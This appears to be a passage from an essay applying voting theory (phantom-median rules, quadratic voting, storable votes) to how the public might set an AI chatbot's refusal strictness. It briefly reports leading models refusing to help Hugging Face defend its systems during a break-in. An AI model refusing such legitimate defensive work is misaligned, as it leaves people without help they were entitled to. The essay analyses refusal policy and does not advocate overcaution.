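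Unlike an AI company, a regulator has no product to sell. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans favour making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. This gives some support for letting an outside body place the phantoms, although people can want a benchmark without wanting a regulator to decide how a divided public should compromise. A regulator may also prefer a particular setting, especially if it expects more blame for a disaster than for a million needless refusals.

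In the United States, the law may also be an obstacle. Frazier argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that regulating the contents of the documents that encode AI models' values raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A government rule about how a chatbot must weigh refusals could face the same objection.

The developer and the regulator could share the job, with each placing two phantoms. Each would do best to put both at its own favourite setting, for the same reason that voters do best to report their peaks. If the developer wants 0.2 and the regulator wants 0.8, the panel's outcome is 0.3, the same as the plain median. Either could have had its favourite by placing all four phantoms. Phantoms with owners have a real-world parallel. Gershkov and colleagues point out that when a law requires an outside body to approve a decision, that body acts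 as a phantom.

### A citizens' panel

Bachmann and colleagues want democratic answers to questions about the process itself, such as how much weight each stakeholder group should get. They suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers, because technical arguments might otherwise override what the public wants. The same council could also decide where the phantoms go.

If the organisers draw the council's members at random, the members have no company or agency to defend, but chance can still produce an unrepresentative council. If 60 per cent of the public is permissive and 40 per cent is strict, a council of 15 has a strict majority about one time in five, and a council of 101 about one time in fifty. The members may also be tempted to settle the dispute themselves by putting every phantom at the setting most of them prefer, which would make the public vote a formality.

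The organisers could reduce this temptation by hiding which end of the scale is which. They might ask where the outcome should fall if 40 per cent of voters want one extreme and 60 per cent want the other. The answers for every possible split determine all the phantoms and necessarily treat the two ends alike. With five voters, the phantoms form two pairs, each symmetric around 0.5. The five lowest of the nine ballots are then the three permissive members' ballots and the two lower phantoms, so the outcome lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A setter who knows which end is which can place the phantoms to produce any outcome from 0.1 to 0.9.

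The drawback is that the council can't treat the ends differently even if its members have a good reason to, such as a belief that misuse does more harm than needless refusals.

### An axiom instead of a person

A general principle can determine where the phantoms go, leaving the setter no choice. If the organisers require proportionality, the phantoms must be evenly spaced. If they require a result that doesn't depend on how the scale is numbered and a rule that treats both ends alike, then with an odd number of voters the only option is the plain median.

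Someone still has to choose the principle. On the panel, proportionality gives 0.4 and the median gives 0.3, so a person who can guess the ballots can recommend whichever principle gives the result they prefer. But neither principle gives 0.7 on these ballots, and a choice between two principles is easier to debate in public than a choice among countless lists of phantom positions.

Proportionality also gives power to whoever numbers the scale. Someone who wants the behaviour now at 0.5 to win can renumber the behaviours at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Phantoms spaced evenly on the new scale mark the same behaviours as the disguised phantoms described above, so the behaviour he wants wins. If the organisers choose even spacing, they should treat the person who draws up the scale as the phantom setter.

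### Letting the voters decide

Letting the voters place the phantoms themselves may seem fairest. Suppose they first choose one location, q, for all the phantoms by plain median, and then vote on the setting. As with phantoms at the status quo, the outcome is q if q lies within the range of the voters' peaks, and otherwise the peak nearest to q.

A voter with peak p therefore has no reason to request any q other than p, since moving q farther from p in either direction never gives her a better outcome. The median of the voters' requests is then the median peak, which always lies within the range of the peaks, so it is also the final outcome. With an odd number of voters, the two votes together give the same result as the plain median. The panel would put all four phantoms at 0.3, and the final outcome would be 0.3.

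This doesn't change if members choose among complete lists of phantoms by majority vote and know one another's peaks. They can predict the outcome of each list, and 0.3 beats every other outcome in a majority vote. The panel would reject evenly spaced phantoms by three votes to two, because three members prefer 0.3 to the 0.4 those phantoms produce.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) makes a similar point about yes/no votes. Suppose a proposal needs a majority or supermajority to pass, and changing that requirement takes the same number of votes. If enough people want the proposal, they can pass it, and its opponents are too few to raise the requirement. If too few people want it, they are also too few to lower the requirement. A vote on the rule can therefore make a difference only if people hold it before they know what they will want.

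The panel should therefore choose its phantoms long before it votes on strictness, preferably for several future decisions at once. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be on the permissive or the strict side has more reason to look for a fair compromise.

### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

If the voters choose the phantoms, they need a rule for doing so, and someone must decide how to choose that rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962 when they asked about the rule for constitutional choices, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barberà and Jackson approach it by looking for rules that a group would not vote to replace.

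In their model, a proposal to change the status quo passes if at least s of n people support it. People don't know what future proposals will be, but each person has a known probability of favouring change. Each prefers the quota s that will put her on the winning side most often. A quota s is *self-stable* if, for every alternative quota, fewer than s people prefer the alternative.

If all members have the same probability of favouring change and n is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This holds even if each member opposes change 99 per cent of the time. No matter how a future vote splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side, so she wants that side to win.

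Some groups have no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of five people. Three favour change half the time and prefer a quota of 2. Another favours change three-eighths of the time and prefers a quota of 3, and the last favours it three-sixteenths of the time and prefers a quota of 4. If the quota is 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two have enough votes to raise it to 3. If it is 4, the first four have enough votes to lower it to 3, and all five want to move away from a quota of 1 or 5.

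A constitution with two quotas, s for ordinary proposals and S for changing s, avoids this. A constitution that uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule is stable for every group. Simple majority puts the most people on the winning side, so any other quota leaves somebody worse off, and that person can block the change.

The common rule of deciding by simple majority and requiring two-thirds to amend that quota can fail. In one example, 11 of 16 people want the quota to be below a majority, which is just enough people to amend it. California's arrangement for school bonds was weaker still. Bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000, 53.4 per cent voted to cut it to 55 per cent.

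Self-stability ends the regress only in the sense that nobody has the votes to reopen the question. Barberà and Jackson stress that they are not judging which constitutions are better, and their theorems cover yes/no votes rather than lists of phantoms. A phantom rule is equivalent to a ladder of yes/no votes, so their reasoning may help with a single hurdle, but not necessarily with the whole ladder. Requiring unanimity would also make an AI policy hard to update, and a new model may require changes to the scale and the phantoms.

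These results assume that every rule counts all voters equally. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) drops that assumption. Suppose five people are each equally likely to be for or against any proposal. Under simple majority, each is on the winning side 69 per cent of the time. If three of them vote to ignore the other two, each of the three wins 75 per cent of the time. Gafni proves that when voters have even odds like these, and those who are indifferent between two rules may vote either way, only a dictatorship is sure to survive a vote to replace it. A panel that can amend its own rules should therefore make equal voting rights harder to change than the phantoms.

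Gafni also doubts that a separate, higher-level rule offers much protection. People who control budgets, appointments and emergency decisions under the ordinary rule can leave the higher one with no practical effect. A company that promises never to touch the phantoms gives up little control if it appoints the people who place them.

### A constitution with its own amendment procedure

*Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) sets out a complete procedure for a group to amend its own rules. The constitution lists everything members can change, from a commission rate to the voting rule itself. For each item, it specifies how to measure the distance between options, how to combine votes and what share of members must support a change. That share is normally half for ordinary items and higher for items that govern how the group changes other items.

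Members first submit sealed ballots stating their ideal values, which they can't revise after the ballots become public. They may then propose compromises. The group adopts the best-scoring proposal among those that enough members prefer to the status quo. If no proposal qualifies, the status quo stays.

Requiring a supermajority to change a single number has the same effect as placing phantoms at the status quo. If the panel's phantoms were all in one location and moving them took two-thirds of the members, a three-to-two vote would leave them where they were. To amend a list of phantoms in different places, the members would also have to agree on how to measure the distance between two lists.

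The required share is the hardest item to amend because it also governs changes to itself. Shapiro and Talmon use the h-rule, in which each member reports the share of members she thinks a change should need. The requirement rises to the highest share x for which at least a share x of the members reported x or more. It falls to a lower value only if the currently required share of members reported that value or less.

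Suppose the requirement is 1/2 and five members report 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 3/4. The requirement rises to 3/5 because three of the five members reported at least that much. Raising it to 2/3 would take four members reporting at least 2/3. Increases under the h-rule follow the uniform phantom rule, so the median of these five ballots and phantoms at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 is also 3/5.

Under the h-rule, members can adopt a stricter requirement only with the level of support it would demand. But they can use the rule only once they have a constitution. In Shapiro and Talmon's main example, five freelancers start with one that already specifies the median, a one-half threshold for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds threshold for amendments. The regress therefore stops at a founding decision that somebody has to make without such a procedure. Members can correct that decision later, but a high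 threshold for amendments gives the founders a lasting advantage.

### Who sets the limits now

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but the public doesn't vote on them.

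OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one attempt to involve the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

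OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they would increase agreement. In the other, a researcher studied the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. Its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

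The reviewers had some reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Participants had judged replies one prompt at a time, and OpenAI notes that they could favour erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. According to the AI news site LLMBase, OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals, erotica for consenting adults and tailored political content. The company itself made both that decision and the one it announced two months later, to allow erotica for adults after all. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive defended the later decision against critics.

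Anthropic ran an earlier experiment that gave the public more control over the wording of the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public submitted statements about how an AI should behave and voted on them through Polis, a platform for online deliberation. Researchers turned the results into a constitution, a written set of principles, and trained a model to follow it. The votes determined which statements had public support, but the researchers decided how to turn those statements into principles, and Anthropic kept the final say over its products. Its staff still write the constitution for its Claude models, and Carlsmith says he helped write it in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

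More recent exercises have collected more opinions, or more detailed ones, but haven't given participants a decision to make. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. OpenAI has released CoVal, an experimental dataset in which people wrote their own criteria for good replies to particular prompts. These data may help explain why people disagree, but they don't determine whose view should prevail.

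Developers also influence the answers by choosing the options. OpenAI tried to represent a range of opinions in the four replies it showed participants, but they could rank only those four. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from 15,000 people in five countries and found that these preferences varied substantially more than the replies of leading models. Options written by a model may therefore leave out what some people want. The same risk applies to the sample replies that mark points on a strictness scale.

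### Safeguards

The organisers should publish the phantoms or the grading curve before voting starts, together with the scale and its sample replies. Voters who know the phantoms or the curve still have no reason to lie. In a related argument for publishing the Model Spec, OpenAI says that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit.

The setter should also explain the compromise for each possible split. For example, it might say that if two of five voters want 1 and three want 0, the setting will be 0.4, because each side's influence should match its share of the voters. A simple test is to swap the two ends of the scale and ask whether the setter would still accept the result. If a developer requires four votes out of five to tighten but only two to loosen, it should have to explain why tightening by mistake is more dangerous than loosening by mistake.

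The organisers should set in advance a date for reviewing the phantoms, so that the setter can't call a review whenever she dislikes a result. Even a scheduled review is risky, because by then the setter has seen past ballots and can guess the next ones. Voters may also misreport in one vote to influence the phantoms for the next. For example, if the setter always moved the phantoms to the previous year's mean, anyone who cared about next year's result would have a reason to exaggerate this year. Reviewers should avoid basing new phantoms on old ballots, and any change should take effect well before the next vote.

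After each vote, the organisers should report the results that other phantom placements would have produced, in a table like the earlier one for the panel. This comparison is meaningful if ballots are honest, because voters would have had no reason to vote differently under those placements. A comparison with the mean isn't meaningful in the same way, because members would have exaggerated if they had known that the mean would decide the result.

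The report should also state the distance between the lowest and highest ballots, which limits how far the setter could have moved the result. The panel's ballots span 0.8 of the scale, so the members would have good reason to question the setter closely.

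## What is lost when strength of feeling is ignored

Every member of the panel has one ballot, however much the outcome matters to her. Suppose the two strict voters run hospitals that criminals have attacked with a chatbot's help, and each step away from their peaks harms them five times as much as it harms the other three. Their ballots are still 0.8 and 0.9, so the median is still 0.3.

Assume that a voter's loss is the distance from her peak to the setting, multiplied by five for the strict voters. At the median, 0.3, the permissive voters lose a total of 0.3 and the strict voters lose 5 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 5.5, for a panel total of 5.8. At 0.8, the permissive voters lose 1.8 and the strict voters lose 0.5, for a total of 2.3. The panel's loss is therefore about two and a half times as large at the median as at 0.8. The total is lower at 0.8 whenever the strict voters care more than one and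 a half times as much as the others.

Better questions on the ballot can't make the rule account for strength of feeling. Suppose the voter who prefers a setting of 0.8 could be either of two people. Both rank all the settings in the same order, but one would lose five times as much as the other from a permissive chatbot. If the rule chose 0.8 when the intense person voted and 0.3 when the milder one did, the milder person would pretend to care more, because he also prefers 0.8. To prevent this, the rule has to give both people the same outcome. Gershkov and colleagues conclude more generally that, without payments, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can't depend on how strongly people feel.

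Asking voters to choose between lotteries reveals only a little more about how strongly they feel. If a voter prefers a setting of 0.5 to a coin flip between 0.3 and 0.8, the organisers learn something about how bad 0.5 is for her compared with the other two. They don't learn whether all her losses are five times as large as somebody else's, because multiplying every loss by five doesn't change which gambles she prefers. To find out who cares more, the organisers need evidence from outside the vote, or they need voters to give up something, such as money or a say in other decisions, in exchange for extra influence.

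### When the median is still the best choice

People on either side can feel strongly. Permissive answers can hurt patients whose hospital loses its computers, and strict ones can hurt people defending computer systems, as Hugging Face found when leading models refused to help it during the July break-in. Biologists also lost most of Fable 5's help when it launched. A patient who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines may need the answer urgently.

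Suppose the voter who prefers 0.1 defends computer systems and loses five times as much as each of the other four voters for the same distance from their preferred setting. The best setting is then 0.1, with a total loss of 1.8, compared with 2.2 at the median of 0.3. If the voter who prefers 0.9 also loses five times as much, the best setting is the median again. Unequal stakes make the median perform worst when the people with the most to lose are mainly on one side of it.

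When each person's loss is proportional to the distance between the setting and their preferred one, the best setting is the median weighted by strength of feeling, which has no more than half of the total weight on either side. The plain median is best when everyone has the same weight, or when the weights on the two sides roughly balance.

The mean is best if everyone's losses count equally but grow with the square of distance, which gives more influence to the voters farthest from the outcome. These are the panel's total losses under the different assumptions:

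| Setting | Equal stakes, loss proportional to distance | Strict voters lose five times as much | Equal stakes, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (median) | 1.40 | 5.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 (uniform phantom rule) | 1.50 | 5.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.46 (mean of honest peaks) | 1.56 | 4.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 2.30 | 1.11 |

The uniform phantom rule does almost as well as the mean when losses are squared. But it does little for the strict voters in the middle column, because it gives 0.4 whether or not they care more than the others. Even when phantoms are placed to maximise expected welfare, their positions depend on a forecast about voters in general, not on how strongly a particular voter feels.

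Squared losses may describe the losses of a professional who can work around a few refusals but not dozens. But losses can also level off, because once a chatbot refuses so much that she stops using it, making it stricter does her no further harm. A compromise that minimises squared losses could then leave her with a chatbot she never uses.

### Losses measured on real preferences

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies what AI training can gain by using strength of feeling, and what it gives up to prevent people from lying about their preferences. In the paper's model, an AI system makes many choices between two options. Each person's preferences are a list of weights on the options' features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney.

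For each choice, the strategyproof rules record which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so no one gains by exaggerating. The rules can combine these votes in any way, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely.

They measured the results of one of these rules, random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of a person drawn at random. They estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices and compared the rule with the choices that would maximise total welfare, counting welfare as the improvement over choosing between the options at random. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides, so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people are evenly split.

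| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Choosing between chatbot replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Distributing donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine accidents | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule therefore kept 58 to 84 per cent of the best possible welfare, and it did better where people agreed more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare, for example when a small group feels very strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. They did not find this pattern in the four datasets.

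These percentages come from a rule that uses chance to choose between pairs of options, so they don't estimate what a median rule would lose on a strictness scale. Using chance reduces the expected net benefit even if everyone cares equally. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer option A and 30 prefer B, all equally strongly. Choosing A gives a net benefit of 40. Following a random person gives A 70 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an expected net benefit of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 = 16. That is a loss of 60 per cent, and none of it comes from ignoring strength of feeling. A majority vote on each choice would avoid this loss and would also be strategyproof in this model.

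### Asking people how much they care

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that AI developers should ask people how much better one reply is than another, not just which is better. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would consider the medical correction far more important. The paper proves that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best model.

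In one study, five raters gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to get the better of two replies. They reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking a reply. A model trained on the amounts predicted new answers with a squared error 56 per cent smaller than that of a model trained on plain comparisons.

So people can express strength of feeling with little extra work. But the raters weren't trying to outvote one another, and no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum treat the task as learning a single preference, the developer's, rather than settling a dispute. They also rescale each rater's amounts to a common spread. That suits their purpose, but on the panel it would erase the difference that matters, which is that some members care more overall than others.

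Suppose the panel's members state their own weights, from 1 to 5, and the organisers take the weighted median. If everyone is honest, the permissive voters have a total weight of 3 and the strict voters have 10, so the outcome is 0.8. But a permissive voter risks nothing by claiming a weight of 5, because putting more weight on her own peak can only pull the outcome towards it or leave it unchanged. Once all five members claim the maximum, the permissive voters outweigh the strict voters by 15 to 10, and the outcome returns to 0.3.

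The outcome is 0.3 even if only the 0.2 and 0.3 voters exaggerate, because the permissive side then leads by 11 to 10. Raising the maximum weight to 100 would only change the number everyone writes down.

### Weights based on facts

Organisers can use weights safely if voters can't change them through their ballots. They might give extra weight to people who live near a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, to hospitals that have reported attacks, or to licensed security testers. For ballots with weights that add up to W, the rule is:

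outcome = the lowest ballot x for which the total weight of ballots at or below x is at least W/2

This rule is strategyproof, like the earlier one that gave two members two votes each. Jennings and colleagues show that their welfare calculations for phantom rules can also include weights.

Giving extra votes to people with a documented stake means giving up equal votes, and a documented stake is only a rough guide to how much somebody cares. A security company may have millions at risk and be indifferent between a threshold of 0.3 and one of 0.5, while a parent with nothing to document may care a great deal. If a licence brings extra votes, some people will get one for that reason. Industry groups will also lobby to have their kind of stake recognised.

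Whoever chooses the weights has much the same power as whoever sets the phantom votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already use this power when they decide whose ratings to train a model on, usually without presenting it as a choice of weights. Publishing the weights would at least let people dispute them.

### A higher percentile

Sometimes the organisers know that errors in one direction cost voters more than errors in the other, without knowing which voters care most. Let a be a voter's loss for each step by which the setting is too permissive for her, and b her loss for each step by which it is too strict. Raising the setting slightly saves a for every voter whose peak is above it and costs b for every voter whose peak is at or below it. The gains and losses balance at this point in the list of peaks:

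best percentile = a / (a + b)

If permissive errors are three times as bad, this gives 3/4, the 75th percentile. The fourth-lowest ballot is the first with at least 75 per cent of the ballots at or below it, so the outcome is 0.8. The total loss there is 2.1, compared with 3.6 at the median. The organisers don't need an exact ratio, because any value between 1.5 and 4 gives 0.8 on these ballots.

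The rule is an order statistic, so it is strategyproof and doesn't depend on the scale's units. But it assumes that every voter has the same ratio of harm from a chatbot that is too strict to harm from one that is too permissive. A security researcher, for example, may suffer far more from a chatbot that is too strict for her than from one that is too permissive.

The organisers could also count the same concern twice. A voter who thinks misuse is worse than needless refusals has already taken this into account when choosing her peak, which might be 0.8 for that reason. The ratio should describe what happens when the setting misses her peak, which is easy to confuse with the general claim that misuse is worse. If the extra harm falls on people who have no vote, the higher percentile is a crude substitute for their ballots.

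Gershkov and colleagues describe a proposal by Gersbach and Pachl for votes on euro-area interest rates, which bases the required majority on a different known fact, the size of the change. A small change would need only a small majority, so that policy could respond to a problem in a few countries, while a drastic change would need broad support. This protects people who would suffer from a large move, but it gives no way to tell whether the people asking for the move are suffering more.

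### Making voters pay

If claiming a strong preference costs money, voters have a reason not to exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it, works as follows:

1. Each voter reports how much money every possible setting would cost her.
2. The organisers choose the setting with the lowest total reported loss.
3. Each voter pays for the effect of her participation on the others.

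The payment is:

payment = the others' total loss at the chosen setting − the lowest total loss they could have had without her

Suppose the panel's losses are in thousands of dollars, and the strict voters lose five times as much per step as the others. The mechanism chooses 0.8. Without the 0.8 voter, it would have chosen 0.9, and the other four would have lost $2,100 in total. They lose $2,300 at 0.8, so the 0.8 voter pays the $200 difference. Nobody else's participation changes the outcome, so nobody else pays.

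A voter can safely report her losses honestly because her own loss plus her payment equals the whole panel's total loss minus an amount she can't affect. She does best when the mechanism minimises that total, which it can do only if she reports truthfully. Jennings and colleagues note that such mechanisms are anonymous, efficient and strategyproof if voters value money in the same way whatever the outcome. These mechanisms avoid the limit on voting rules without payments.

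The three permissive voters get a setting they dislike, and the mechanism doesn't compensate them. The organisers can't simply divide the payments among the members, because a member who expects a share would have a reason to make the others pay more.

Two voters can also manipulate it by colluding, which they can't do under the phantom median rules. Suppose the 0.2 and 0.3 voters both report a peak of 0.3 and losses a hundred times as large as their real ones. The outcome is then 0.3, and neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have produced the same outcome.

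The most serious objection to measuring strength of feeling in money is that the amounts also depend on wealth. An AI company could truthfully report that a stricter filter would cost it $50 million, and thousands of users who care deeply might not be able to match that. Many people would regard a safety policy chosen this way as sold to the highest bidder.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting also charges for influence, but voters buy votes instead of reporting their losses. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014), voters choose between two options and pay v² dollars for v votes. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

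The square makes each additional vote more expensive than the last. If a voter would gain u from winning and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by p, an extra vote is worth pu to her. When she already has v votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs her at a rate of 2v. She stops buying when the two are equal:

v = pu / 2

If votes are priced quadratically and everyone sees the same chance that one more vote will change the outcome, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake wins. No other pricing rule has this property. At a constant price per vote, for example, a voter who found one vote worth buying would want as many as she could afford.

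Suppose the panel chooses between 0.3 and 0.8. Each permissive voter would lose 0.5 if 0.8 won, and each strict voter would lose 2.5 if 0.3 won. If each permissive voter pays $1 for one vote and each strict voter pays $25 for five, 0.8 wins by ten votes to three.

Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected welfare loss shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, provided that people's values are independent draws from a distribution everyone knows. The proof is harder than the simple argument suggests because p isn't exactly the same for everyone. When one side has more at stake on average, most voters on both sides buy very few votes, so an extreme opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the electorate's size, so it may be negligible in a large public vote but not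 on a panel of five.

Unlike a median rule, quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, because a voter's best number of votes depends on how close they expect the result to be. The theorem also covers only two options. Economists had earlier proposed quadratic prices for quantities that can take any value, but Lalley and Weyl say their results have no direct implications for those models. The panel could vote on 0.3 against 0.8, but whoever chose those two settings could shape the outcome.

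One way to reduce the influence of wealth is to give everyone the same number of credits to spend over several issues. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies such systems and explores new ways for voters to collude in them. Vote trading is attractive because the credits needed on an issue equal the square of the number of votes. Suppose one voter cares only about cybersecurity and another only about explicit content, and each has 100 credits. On her own, each can buy ten votes on her issue. If both spend 50 credits on each issue, each voter gets about seven votes on each, so both issues receive about 14.

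### Saving votes for what matters most

*Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) describes how members of a committee that meets regularly can save a vote for a later decision and use their saved votes when they care most. This method needs neither money nor a quadratic formula. It doesn't maximise welfare in general, but it typically raises expected welfare if the committee is large enough, preferences aren't too polarised or there are enough meetings ahead.

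For large elections with several questions, a simpler version gives everyone one regular vote per question and one bonus vote for any question. The panel could adapt this by giving each member one bonus ballot. Suppose the panel votes on strictness and explicit content. The strict voters use their bonus ballots on strictness, and the others use theirs on explicit content. The strictness ballots are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median is 0.8.

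Members still have no reason to misreport their peaks, as long as what they want on one question doesn't depend on the other, because each question has an ordinary weighted median wherever the bonus ballots go. But members have to guess where their bonus will make a difference. A strict voter who expects to lose on strictness may use her bonus on explicit content, even if she cares less about it. The experiments with storable votes have used yes/no questions, so the numerical version remains untested.

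In laboratory experiments, people coped with the guessing better than the theory might suggest. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003), in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found that participants didn't follow the theoretical equilibrium, which is hard to calculate, but did cast more votes when they cared more. This was enough to bring efficiency very close to what theory predicted. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, predicted that a minority would win mainly when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, and their experiments matched this prediction.

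In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) asked voters in student elections how much they cared about each contest and simulated the effect of a bonus vote. In the simulations, a minority with particularly strong preferences won at least one contest 15 to 30 per cent of the time, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95 per cent of those cases.

*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) provides the most detailed comparison. Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large building projects. Each person divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each one mattered to them. About half then cast a bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic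 voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes, or fewer votes with more weight each.

Neither the bonus vote nor quadratic voting changed any of the four results. To see what might happen with other voters from the same population, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates from each group's answers and measured how much of the possible improvement over random decisions each method achieved. The two groups happened to differ in their views on immigration, so Casella and Sanchez also ran simulations that corrected for this. In the corrected simulations, the bonus vote achieved 91 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 84 per cent for majority voting in the same group. Quadratic voting achieved 98 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for majority voting in its group.

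Those gains are modest, and in the uncorrected simulations the average differences from majority voting weren't statistically significant. The new methods also sometimes reduced total welfare. With a bonus vote, the minority won at least one issue in 29 per cent of the corrected simulations, and total welfare fell in 22 per cent of those cases. With quadratic voting, the minority won at least one issue in 38 per cent of the corrected simulations, and total welfare fell in 17 per cent of those cases.

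For example, supporters of the immigration proposal in the bonus-vote group cared more in total, but it still failed by 181 votes to 170. Among people who used their bonus vote on it, opponents had given the question an average of 44 points and supporters 56, but each bonus vote counted the same regardless of how strongly the voter cared.

The study's 100-point scale also can't show who cares more overall, because everyone has the same total to divide among the issues. A person who feels strongly about all four counts no more than someone who is nearly indifferent to them. Any system with equal budgets has the same limit, so a bonus ballot won't help the panel's strict voters if they care five times as much as the others about every issue.

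### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) extends the idea of a budget to whole preferences. It proves that when a group links a decision with many independent copies of it, the welfare lost because people have incentives to lie becomes negligible.

Their example has two people and a series of yes/no decisions. On each decision, a person's gain from "yes" is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. In an ordinary vote, any disagreement is a tie, which they settle with a coin. When one of them cares twice as much as the other, the coin picks the wrong side half the time. Asking how much they care about a single decision doesn't help, since both would say 2. With several decisions, the group can ration the claims:

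1. The organisers work out how often people are likely to hold each preference.
2. Each person reports a preference for every decision but has to use each one that often. Over 100 decisions, they report each of the four values 25 times.
3. The organisers treat all the reports as true and choose the option with the higher total for each decision.

A person who reports a 1 as a 2 has to report some 2 as a 1. This makes her more likely to win a decision she cares about less and lose one she cares about more, so the switch doesn't help her. She may still have to misreport a few preferences if she feels a strong "yes" on 30 decisions but can report only 25. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of these forced misreports falls in proportion to 1/√K for K decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions.

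According to the original theorem, people would lie as seldom as the quotas allow. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) describes an exception. Suppose a person faces three decisions and has to name each of A, B and C as her favourite once. Her true favourites are A, A and B. She could tell only one lie by reporting A, C and B. But if getting C would be terrible when she wants A, she may prefer to tell two lies by reporting A, B and C. The paper also shows that the theorem holds with a looser limit on lies, and that the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

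The method applies to any finite list of options, including a five-level strictness scale, and to decisions taken one after another. It also works in some cases where payments fail. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object and either can walk away, no mechanism for a single sale can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, but linking many such sales comes close.

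The assumptions behind the quotas are a serious obstacle to using them for AI policy. The organisers need to know how often people hold each preference, and the preferences have to be independent from one decision to the next. They probably aren't independent, because someone who wants a strict cybersecurity setting probably wants a strict biology setting too. A company might also have only ten settings to put to a vote, which is too few for the quotas to fit most people well. And if a new danger appears after a voter has used all her strong reports, she can't report a strong preference about it.

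With three or more people, the mechanism also has to prevent groups from coordinating. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism checks whether the pattern of reports is plausible for independent, honest voters. If it isn't, the mechanism replaces some reports with random ones. A panel might reasonably object to a rule that replaces its members' ballots when those ballots look suspicious.

### Fanatics and exaggeration

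Ignoring strength of feeling also has advantages. Galton wanted to keep cranks from having more influence than other people, and some cranks care a great deal. If the 0.9 voter cared a thousand times as much as each of the others, minimising the total loss would mean giving her 0.9 every time, whereas a median rule gives her one vote like everyone else. It also gives voters no reason to work themselves up before the vote or exaggerate how much they care.

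Strong feelings aren't always well founded. Someone might want a strict chatbot because they believed a false story about it, and an advocacy group can make its supporters angrier without giving them any new information. Commercial stakes can be real and very large, but under an equal vote an AI company's employees have the same influence as anyone else, however much revenue depends on the setting.

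This defence is less convincing when a permissive setting exposes a few people to grave harm. But the vote doesn't have to be their only protection. Casella and Sanchez leave basic rights to the courts and use their voting methods for ordinary political preferences. Similarly, a law could require the chatbot to refuse the most dangerous requests and let the panel decide how strict it should be with other requests.

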